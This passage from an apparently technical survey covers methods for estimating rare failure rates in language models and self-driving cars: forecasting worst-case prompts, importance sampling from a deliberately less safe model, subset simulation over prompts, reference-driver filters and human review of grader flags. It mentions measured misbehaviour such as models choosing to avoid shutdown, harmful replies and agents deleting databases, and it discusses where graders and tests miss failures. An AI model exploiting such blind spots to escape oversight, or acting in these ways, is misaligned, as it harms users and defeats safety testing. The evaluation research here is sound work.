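The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the baseline. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that even these errors were small in absolute terms. The average error fell from 2.0 orders with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

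In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling replies. A model can reveal the same information in other words, so p understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

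They also tested multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown, and varied the instructions given to the model. The average error was 0.05. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the model prefer the misaligned option. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

Besides the highest elicitation probability, which is not a failure rate, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of prompts with a p above some threshold and the chance of at least one failure in n conversations. That chance is the closest of the three to a failure rate, and their forecasts of it from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

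The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of prompts, but checking this would be extremely expensive. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real attackers adapt.

Extrapolation, like importance sampling, can miss a failure region. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including such a prompt, so the line in the example would still predict 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. But those 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including the phrase, in which case the true value is 100%.

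### Sampling replies from a less safe model

A tester can estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt by sending that prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer when Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable reply, but 74.0% got at least one when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request.

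A request counts toward the 74% even if 9,999 of its 10,000 replies are safe, so the figure doesn't mean that the model fails 74% of the time. Grader errors could also account for part of the rise. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests with only safe replies would appear to have a harmful one.

The repeated samples revealed differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama-3.1-8B on single replies but reached 63.9% after 10,000 replies, while Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to only 27.1%.

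Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the same model. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the less safe version gives one once in five. In 500 replies from the less safe version, about 100 are harmful. If each harmful reply has a weight of 1/2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

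The less safe version has to stay close to the original. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences accumulate. If the less safe version makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the reply's weight is about 1/50. Angell and colleagues limit how far the two versions diverge and use the cross-entropy method to choose between candidates.

Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain replies and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimates for flattery and invented facts also needed fewer samples, and the reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

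But 10,000 plain replies are a weak check on the rarest failures. If the true rate is one in 10,000, they contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. The researchers also left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures. Confirming one of their published estimates, 5 × 10⁻¹², would take hundreds of billions of replies. Such an estimate could be far too low if the original model's rare failures take a form that the less safe version seldom produces.

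The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues describe work by Dorman and others that instead samples rare replies with Markov chain Monte Carlo, but its experiments were about the readability of stories written by a small model.

### From one prompt to all prompts

A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how often the model fails on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

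The researchers then used a sample of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new versions of questions already in the sample, and because there were only about twice as many unseen prompts as sampled ones.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to average the probabilities of failure over the prompts that people actually send. The tester could take prompts from recorded conversations, as in deployment simulation, and use importance sampling on the replies. Angell and colleagues suggest a similar method that draws prompts from a model of ordinary users, but they haven't tried it.

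Suppose a tester does this with 10,000 recorded prompts and finds an average failure probability of 2 in a million. Drawing one ordinary reply to each prompt would have had a 98% chance of showing no failures, so importance sampling adds a lot of information about rare replies, but none about any kind of prompt missing from the sample. By the rule of three, such a kind could make up 3 in 10,000 of all prompts. If the model always failed on it, the failure rate would be about 300 in a million, or 150 times the estimate.

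### Subset simulation over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies subset simulation to prompts. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models.

Subset simulation makes small random changes to a scenario, which is difficult with words. RareTrap therefore starts from a list of 200 random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 points in the space where a small language model, the surrogate, represents tokens. The token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. This lets the tester change the numbers slightly instead of the words.

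Eshra and colleagues looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power, and for extremely repetitive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, reached the length limit as follows:

| Level | Minimum reply length in tokens | Share of the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
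| 4 | 20,000 | 0.335 | 3.35 in 10,000 |

This took 3,700 prompts. If prompts from the same chain were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 prompts to match it.

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of these cases, its hidden reasoning used up the allowance, so the user would have received no answer. Both commercial models choose their words partly at random, so their figures reflect both rare prompts and rare replies. The researchers removed this randomness for the ten open models.

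The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts, which the formula builds without regard to grammar or meaning. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

Even that comparison depends on the surrogate, and changing the surrogate moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. With one surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was estimated to be about 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to give an extremely repetitive reply, and with another, seven times as likely.

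The researchers checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four configurations, and its average estimates fell within the margin of error each time. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. Many of the behaviours they studied weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so RareTrap used the plain-sampling estimate.

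Length and repetition also suit the method because they increase gradually. Subset simulation needs intermediate levels, and many language model failures, such as an agent deleting a database, have no obvious ones. A grader's score from 1 to 10 could provide levels, but many replies would get the same score, and Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate.

### Agents that take many steps

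None of the experiments above involved an agent working through a long task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* explicitly excludes agents because it assumes that tasks are independent, but an agent's memory and tools link one step to the next. Wu and Hilton cite two attempts from 2024, by Phuong and others and by Højmark and others, to estimate models' success rates on capability tests they rarely pass.

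Angell and colleagues outline how importance sampling could extend to several turns. The tester simulates the user's messages and multiplies the weights of all the model's replies. The variation in the weights also multiplies with each turn, as it does with each extra parameter in a driving scenario. If the average squared weight is 2 for each turn and the turns are independent, the average square of the combined weight is about 1,000 after ten turns, so the tester may need hundreds of times as many runs. Reasoning models pose the same problem within a single reply, because the weight has to cover the hidden reasoning as well as the answer.

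Methods for testing self-driving cars may help here. Feng and colleagues kept their weights from becoming extreme by changing only one car's behaviour, and only at critical moments. A tester could similarly use the less safe model only when the agent is about to run a command that can't be undone.

A tester could also split the task into stages, as in subset simulation. Suppose an agent gains write access to a live database in 2% of simulated tasks. The tester saves the full state of 50 such runs at that moment and continues each one 100 times with fresh randomness. If 10 of the 5,000 continuations delete the database, the estimated rate is 0.02 × 0.002, or 4 in 100,000 tasks. But all 10 deletions may come from one saved state, so the evidence can be much weaker than 5,000 independent runs would provide. The tester also has to restore the simulated files and tools exactly before each continuation.

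### What each method estimates

| Work | Probability it estimates | Access it needs | How far the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A random artificial prompt makes the model write one chosen token | Weights, and the exact probability of each prompt for importance sampling | Against 4.3 billion prompts, for probabilities of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, on models with up to four layers |
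| Kim and colleagues | The majority answer to a random version of a maths problem is wrong | Replies | Against stored replies to the full set of versions, on three small models |
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest of n prompts causes a failure; also the share of risky prompts and the chance of any failure | Token probabilities, or many replies to each prompt | On sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the test, from the same source |
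| Angell and colleagues | One fixed prompt gets a harmful reply | Weights | Against 10,000 plain replies per prompt, so only down to about one in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | A random artificial prompt gets an extremely long or repetitive reply | Replies | Against plain sampling in four configurations |

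## Filtering the simulated failures

A search may return thousands of failures, and many will be useless. Some come from defects in the simulator, some are crashes that nobody could have prevented, and hundreds may repeat one fault. Testers therefore check, in this order, whether each failure is valid, avoidable, serious and new. Each filter also removes some failures that matter.

### Validity

A valid failure is physically possible, lies inside the operational design domain and doesn't result from a simulator defect. A short program can catch many invalid failures, such as those in which two cars overlap at the start or a pedestrian moves at 15 m/s.

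Simple limits also remove events that could really happen. Suppose a tester discards every run in which another car decelerates at more than 10 m/s², because tyres can hardly brake a car harder than that. This also discards runs in which the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6,122 simulated tests drawn at random from a collection of over 32,000 that originates from a lane-keeping competition. The competition kept out impossible roads by accepting only continuous roads that fit on the map and never cross themselves, but the tests also contain no junctions, roundabouts or sharp zigzags.

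Filtering by operational design domain needs similar care. If fog forms during a drive and the car continues at full speed and crashes, the crash happens outside the domain, but the car was still inside the domain when it failed to notice the fog.

A tester can check for a simulator defect by rerunning the failure. Restarting a few seconds before the crash saves time, but it is unreliable for most of the eight open driving systems that Li and colleagues tested. Such a system may handle a manoeuvre from the beginning but fail it when started partway through, or the reverse, so a crash that disappears in a shortened rerun may still be real.

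Simulator defects can also hide failures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines videos in which a neural network continues a driving scene. When a video shows no collision, reviewers record the apparent reason. Sometimes a road user steers away, but sometimes it fades out of the picture or the whole scene freezes. Testers who check only the failures for defects will miss crashes hidden this way, so the validity check should include a sample of the passes.

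### Whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash

In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, the software avoided most of the crashes that someone else had caused, so a filter for simulated failures has to consider more than who caused the crash.

Testers instead use a reference driver, a model of a competent and attentive human. They put it in place of the system under test, and if it also crashes, they label the crash unavoidable.

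UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains two such models. In the simpler one, UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes a driver who responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. The driver notices the other car once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
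3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The driver never swerves.

The gradual build-up has about the same effect as another 0.3 seconds of delay. For a speed difference Δv, this driver therefore needs a gap of roughly

1.45 × Δv + Δv²/(2 × 7.6).

If the other car is 10 m/s slower, that comes to 21 metres. De Gelder and Op den Camp's attentive driver, who reacts sooner but brakes less hard, needs 17.5 metres. A car that braked at 7.6 m/s² with no delay would need 6.6 metres.

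Suppose the other car cuts in at 20 metres and the system under test hits it. The regulation's driver model would also have hit it, at about 4 m/s, so a tester using that model discards the failure, while one using De Gelder and Op den Camp's model keeps it. Even if no human could have avoided the crash, better software might have, and UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some of the crashes it classes as unpreventable. Labelling such crashes separately is therefore better than deleting them.

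The regulation's other model, the fuzzy safety model, uses the other car's sideways speed to predict whether the paths will meet. It brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² when the gap is uncomfortable and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which human drivers had narrowly avoided crashing. The simpler model reacted in 34 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds relative to the human. It braked later than the human in 27 and crashed in three. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

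The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the researchers used only near-crashes, in which the drivers by definition avoided crashing. But only three of the 685 events in the original selection were crashes, so excluding them can't explain much of the result. Used as a filter, the simpler model would classify some crashes as unavoidable even though ordinary drivers avoid them. The fuzzy model might make the opposite mistake and count crashes that no human could have prevented as failures of the system.

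### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo's model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its reaction time depends on the situation. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what a driver would initially expect, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. Annotators mark when evidence against this expectation first appears and when it is complete. A statistical model based on real drivers who were watching the road converts these times into a single reaction time. NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and may also swerve to either side.

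*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software on the Chandler crashes. The work dates from 2022, so the results describe the software as it was then. Of the 39 simulations in which the software had to respond to another road user, the researchers set aside three in which another vehicle hit the car from behind and 20 in which the software avoided the crash without urgent braking or steering. In the other 16, the software avoided 12 crashes (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

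The difference in avoided crashes comes from two cases. If the two drivers were equally good, both cases would favour the same driver half the time. The injury estimates are more informative, because the software did better in all six cases where NIEON crashed. In three of those, NIEON hadn't reacted before the impact.

Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON as a benchmark, but a tester could also use it as a filter, discarding every crash that NIEON couldn't avoid. In their results, NIEON crashed in all four cases in which the software crashed, so this filter would have left the tester with no failures.

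NIEON also starts with the software's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict. If the software crashes because it approached a blind junction too fast, NIEON probably crashes too. The filter then discards a crash that a careful driver would have prevented by slowing down earlier.

Waymo (2026) has introduced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, which it says can also model this kind of early caution. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the underlying research. The model repeats four steps:

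1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it is growing, so distant vehicles are harder to judge.
2. It predicts several possible paths for that vehicle and favours those that obey traffic rules, unless the vehicle is already breaking them.
3. It adds up how badly its current plan fits these predictions. When the total passes a threshold, it makes a new plan.
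4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks one that balances safety against staying in its lane, keeping its speed and avoiding harsh manoeuvres.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to decide on a new plan and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three types of emergency. In one version of a test where an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. The match with people is encouraging, but it also means the tester must decide how often a reference driver has to escape before a crash counts as avoidable. All three tests began with an emergency, so they provide little evidence about early caution. Waymo's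 announcement gives no results for its own software against ReD.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that existing rule-based models, such as the regulation's simpler driver, handle only one to three interacting road users, so a tester shouldn't rely on them for a crowded junction with a dozen.

### Severity

The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. In the cut-in above, where a 20-metre gap is closing at 10 m/s, it is 2 seconds.

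Time to collision can miss a dangerous encounter when two paths cross. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 metres from the point where a cyclist is crossing. The car will arrive in 2 seconds, and the cyclist will be clear in 1.7. If both keep their speed and course, they never touch, so the time to collision is undefined. But the car will be only 4.5 metres away when the cyclist gets clear, and a slight wobble could be fatal.

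Post-encroachment time captures this. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it, here 2 − 1.7 = 0.3 seconds. But if the car brakes as hard as it can, stops just short of the cyclist and drives on five seconds later, the post-encroachment time is over five seconds and the encounter looks harmless. Recording the car's hardest braking as well would reveal the danger.

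The severity of an actual crash depends on who is hit and how fast. Scanlon and colleagues estimated the probability of a serious injury in each crash, using the change in speed and the direction of impact for vehicle occupants, then added up the probabilities. This is safer than discarding every crash below a cut-off. Suppose one crash has a 40% risk of serious injury and 20 others have a 1% risk each. The total is 0.6 expected serious injuries, but a 5% cut-off would discard the 20 minor crashes, which account for a third of it.

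Minor failures are also worth keeping for repairing the system. A collision at 4 m/s may only dent a bumper, but the late braking that caused it could kill someone at a higher speed.

### Duplicates

If a search finds the same fault 900 times, the developer still has only one fault to repair. Testers have to group failures by cause to recognise duplicates, and similar-looking crashes don't always have the same cause. For example, Norden and colleagues found four clusters in OpenPilot's failures, but these describe the weather and the relative speed rather than what went wrong in the software.

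A better starting point is the earliest mistake in each run. The software may have failed to detect the other car, detected it but predicted the wrong path, or predicted the path correctly but planned badly. The earliest mistake is harder to identify in an end-to-end system, because its single network has no separate stages to inspect.

Grouping can hide a rare fault's crashes among those of a common one. Suppose 880 of the 900 crashes come from late detection and 20 from bad planning. A tester who examines 30 crashes at random has about a 50% chance of seeing any of the 20. Fixing the detection fault and rerunning all 900 simulations is more reliable, because most of the 20 should still crash.

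### The same filters for language models

For a language model, the validity filter removes conversations that couldn't plausibly happen, or in which the simulated tools give contradictory results. If an agent overwrites a file that the simulator had listed as empty, the simulator may be at fault. But a filter that removes everything odd would also remove realistic conversations, such as those where users paste in broken text or make bizarre requests, or where an attacker hides strange-looking instructions in a web page.

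Simulated tools can also hide failures. An agent may issue a command to delete a database and receive an invented "permission denied" message, so the tester should check for the command as well as for any damage.

A scenario with no acceptable action is the equivalent of an unavoidable crash. Suppose an agent discovers fraud, and the grader counts both reporting it and staying silent as failures. To catch such scenarios, the tester can write at least one acceptable response in advance and check that the grader passes it. Asking the user or stopping work is often acceptable, so a scenario that seems to have no acceptable action may only need grader instructions that allow these responses.

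As with NIEON, the judgment depends on the starting point. An agent that deleted its only backup at step 12 may have no good option left at step 40. A tester who examines only the last step would excuse the failure, even though the agent could have avoided it earlier.

Rating severity requires a scale of harm, which might run from an error the user will notice, to a loss that someone can reverse, to a permanent loss affecting many people. Scores from a tool such as Bloom instead measure how strongly a behaviour appears. Mild encouragement to stop taking medicine could score 4 and still be more dangerous than enthusiastic agreement that a pet is telepathic, which could score 9.

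To find duplicates, a tester can have a language model summarise what went wrong in each transcript and group the summaries. Grouping whole transcripts tends to sort them by topic, so all the conversations about databases would end up together even if their failures had different causes. The tester can then check a suspected cause by changing it. If an agent deletes files because of one ambiguous sentence in its instructions, rewording that sentence should stop most of the failures in the group.

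### How filtering changes a failure rate

Filtering changes the event that a failure rate refers to. Suppose a tester draws 100,000 runs from the exposure distribution and 60 of them fail:

| Filters applied | Failures left | Runs left | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100,000 | 6.0 |
| Validity | 50 | 98,000 | 5.1 |
| Validity and avoidability | 30 | 98,000 | 3.1 |
| Validity, avoidability and severity | 18 | 98,000 | 1.8 |

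All four rates are correct, but they measure different things. The last is the rate of serious failures that a competent driver could have avoided.

The validity filter removes invalid runs whether they passed or failed. This works if the simulator breaks down at random. If it breaks down mostly in difficult scenarios, the remaining runs are too easy, and the tester has to repair the simulator and rerun those scenarios. A run that ends in an unavoidable crash stays in the total because such situations occur in real traffic.

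The duplicate filter has no row because a tester should never use it when estimating a rate. If the 18 remaining failures come from three faults, users will still experience all 18. Grouping can show how much each fault contributes to the rate. With importance sampling, the tester adds up the weights in each group rather than counting the failures.

In the Chandler study, the same simulations give different avoidance rates depending on which cases are counted. Waymo's software avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) when it had to respond to another driver. The rate is 32 of 36 (89%) without the three rear-end collisions, and 12 of 16 (75%) among only the cases that required urgent action.

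The tester must therefore choose the filters, including the reference driver and every threshold, before seeing the results. Suppose one of 3,000 independent runs fails, and the tester then finds a reason to discard it. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but the correct bound with one failure is about 0.16%. If a filter proves faulty, the tester can correct it, apply the new version to all the runs and report both results. Any published rate should come with the filters, the number of cases each one removed and the unfiltered rate.

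A comparison with human drivers needs to apply the same filters to both crash records. Ordinary crash statistics include crashes in which someone else hit the driver without warning. If a developer removes such crashes from the system's record but leaves them in the human one, a system that is no safer than a human will appear safer.

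## Deciding which cases people should review

Reading a million simulated conversations at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, so an automated grader labels all of them and people read a small share. To confirm serious failures, people should read the conversations most likely to contain one. To measure the grader's errors, they also need to read a random sample, nearly all of which will be uneventful.

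Suppose that 100 of the million conversations are true failures, and that the grader flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the rest (its specificity).

### Why the raw rate is eleven times too high

In a million conversations with 100 real failures, the grader flags 90 of the failures. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flags are real failures, and counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of 1,090 per million instead of the true 100.

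*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates daily what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content would overestimate it by 90%. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. It also treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts have checked the cases that contribute most to it.

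False alarms can hide real improvements too. If the next version of the model fails half as often, the number of flags falls only from 1,090 to about 1,045, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. Let θ be the true failure rate, p the share of conversations flagged, r the sensitivity and s the specificity. Flags come from caught failures and false alarms, so

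p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1)/(r + s − 1).

In the example this is 0.00009/0.899, or 100 per million, which is the correct rate. But if the tester believes the specificity is 99.85% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate is (0.00109 − 0.0015)/0.8985, or about −460 per million. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the other direction, to 99.95%, gives about 660 per million.

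Errors of this size are normal. Measuring specificity on 4,000 conversations that people have judged harmless gives a standard error of 0.05 points. Estimating the failure rate to within 50% would take about 1.9 million such conversations, nearly twice as many as the test contains.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language-model graders and derive a confidence interval for it. By their formula, the best way to divide the human labels in the example is about 1,000 harmless conversations for every failure, because uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to just over 1. In the example they add up to 1.899, but the correction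 is still useless because failures are so rare.

### The failures that the grader misses

A faster solution is to read all 1,090 flagged conversations, which takes about 55 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 failures and reject 1,000 false alarms. The tester no longer has to estimate the specificity from a separate sample, and the confirmed rate of 90 per million is only 10% too low.

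However, the tester doesn't know that the estimate is only 10% too low. The ten missed failures are among 998,910 unflagged conversations, so people would have to read about 100,000 conversations for each failure they found. Someone who reads 1,000 has a 1% chance of finding any. If people read 3,000 and find no failures, there could still be up to about 1,000 missed failures, by the rule of three.

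The number of flags is almost no help in estimating how many failures the grader missed. If the grader caught only 20% of failures instead of 90%, it would raise 1,020 flags instead of 1,090. A sensitivity that low is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a grader caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in agents that handle customers' transactions. In one test that contained defects, it flagged nothing.

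A tester can measure the grader's sensitivity by running it on failures that people have already confirmed, such as those found by a search. If it catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity on such failures is probably between 83% and 94%. But failures found by a search may be more blatant than those in real use, which would make this estimate too high.

### Rules for choosing cases

A tester can combine five selection rules:

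1. Read every flag that the grader rates as severe, preferably with two reviewers. A false alarm takes a few minutes to read, while a severe failure that nobody confirms could reach users.
2. Read cases near the grader's threshold. If it scores conversations from 1 to 10 and flags those with 7 or more, the 6s are likely to include some narrow misses. This doesn't help with a failure that the grader scored as 1.
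3. Read cases on which two graders disagree.
4. Read a few cases from each new cluster of similar conversations, even if the grader passed them all. A new cluster may contain a kind of failure that the grader's instructions don't mention.
5. Read a random sample of unflagged runs. This is the only rule that gives every unflagged run a chance of selection, including failures that look ordinary to every automatic tool.

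Disagreement between graders can be a very efficient way to choose which conversations people should review. Suppose a second grader has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. Among the conversations that the first grader passed, the second flags nine of the ten missed failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. If people review only these flagged conversations, they read about 110 for each missed failure they find, instead of 100,000 without the second grader.

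The saving in review time depends on the graders making independent mistakes. Two graders built on the same model, or given the same instructions, may miss the same failures, and reviewing their disagreements would not reveal those failures. A tester should therefore choose graders that differ as much as possible and still review the random sample.

Driving companies also have to sort large numbers of events. In Waymo's published analysis of takeovers, simulation cleared nearly all of them first, and the researchers then examined 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. A tester who copies this method should also have people examine some of the cleared takeovers, since the simulation can miss collisions. Choosing which events people should examine doesn't seem to have been the most pressing concern at the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied, since none of the 12 open questions its practitioners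 proposed was about it.

### Sampling with known probabilities

Testers can also use cases chosen by rule to estimate the failure rate if they know each conversation's chance of selection. They count each failure as one divided by that chance. The simplest method is stratified sampling, in which testers divide the conversations into groups, or strata, and read a fixed number at random from each.

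Suppose eight of the ten missed failures scored just below the threshold. A typical result would be:

| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Each failure counts as | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| All others | 988,910 | 1,000 | 989 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 98 per million after 4,590 readings, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 5. But reviewers found no failures in 1,000 readings from the last stratum, which by the rule of three is consistent with nearly 3,000 missed failures there. A stratum with no observed failures adds nothing to the standard error, so the formula can understate the uncertainty, just as importance sampling gives a small error bar when it misses a whole failure region.

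If a reviewer opens a conversation on a hunch, the chance of selecting that conversation is unknown. The developer should fix any fault it reveals, but the tester can't assign the failure a weight when estimating the failure rate.

Pinterest varies the chance of selection continuously, selecting content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that no item's chance is zero. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score put 6 to 11 times more violations into the sample than selecting by views alone. But relying too much on the score can make estimates less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection received very large weights.

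Other evidence favours a simpler design. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, grouped answers by the grader's score and had people label the same share of every group. In their main tests, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They also found that labelling unequal shares can increase the error when the grader is confident about cases on which human judgements vary. But their data covered common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer. In the example here, a proportional sample of 10,000 conversations would include only 11 of the 1,090 flags, so a tester looking for rare failures has to read a larger share of the flagged group.

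### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the grader's average over all the data and subtract its average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = (1/N) Σ g(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (g(xⱼ) − yⱼ).

Here g is 1 if the grader flags a conversation and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the human label on the same scale. The first sum covers the N conversations that only the grader labels, and the second covers the n that people label too. The estimate is right on average however biased the grader is, as long as the human labels are correct.

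With n = 10,000, the human sample contains about ten false alarms on average. If it contains 13 false alarms and no missed failures, the estimate is 0.00109 − 0.0013, or −210 per million. With seven false alarms and no missed failures, the estimate is +390 per million.

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the method narrows the interval when the grader's errors vary much less than the outcome. For rare failures, this means more than half of the flagged cases must be real failures. In the example only 8% are, so the method makes the estimate about three times less precise than it would be without the grader.

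A later version of the method multiplies the grader's labels by a weight λ in both sums. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ can make its variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. A λ of 0 ignores the grader, and the best value in the example is about 0.08. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to each stratum separately, with its own λ, because a grader may be accurate on some kinds of question and poor on others.

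The table compares ways to use 10,000 human readings in the example:

| Method | Standard error, failures per million |
|---|---|
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 350 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 320 |
| Random sample, grader ignored | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 96 |
| All 1,090 flags and 8,910 random unflagged conversations | 33 |

Reviewing every flagged case works best because it removes the false alarms instead of estimating their number. Even so, the reviewers have a 91% chance of finding no missed failures in the sample of unflagged cases. The tester would then report 90 confirmed failures per million and, by the rule of three, an upper limit of about 430 per million.

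Random human checks are still necessary when several graders are used. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with graders that were biased, that shared most of their errors, or that all failed on the same 8% of cases. Worse graders made the method less efficient, but its intervals remained valid each time because people labelled cases chosen at random with known probabilities.

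### How well graders and people agree

Studies usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

In some recent safety studies, graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether 90 model replies broke a given rule, with two people judging each reply. The grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). In a balanced sample of 80 examples from *Chain of Risk* (2026), κ for the final replies was 0.74 between graders and people and 0.68 between people.

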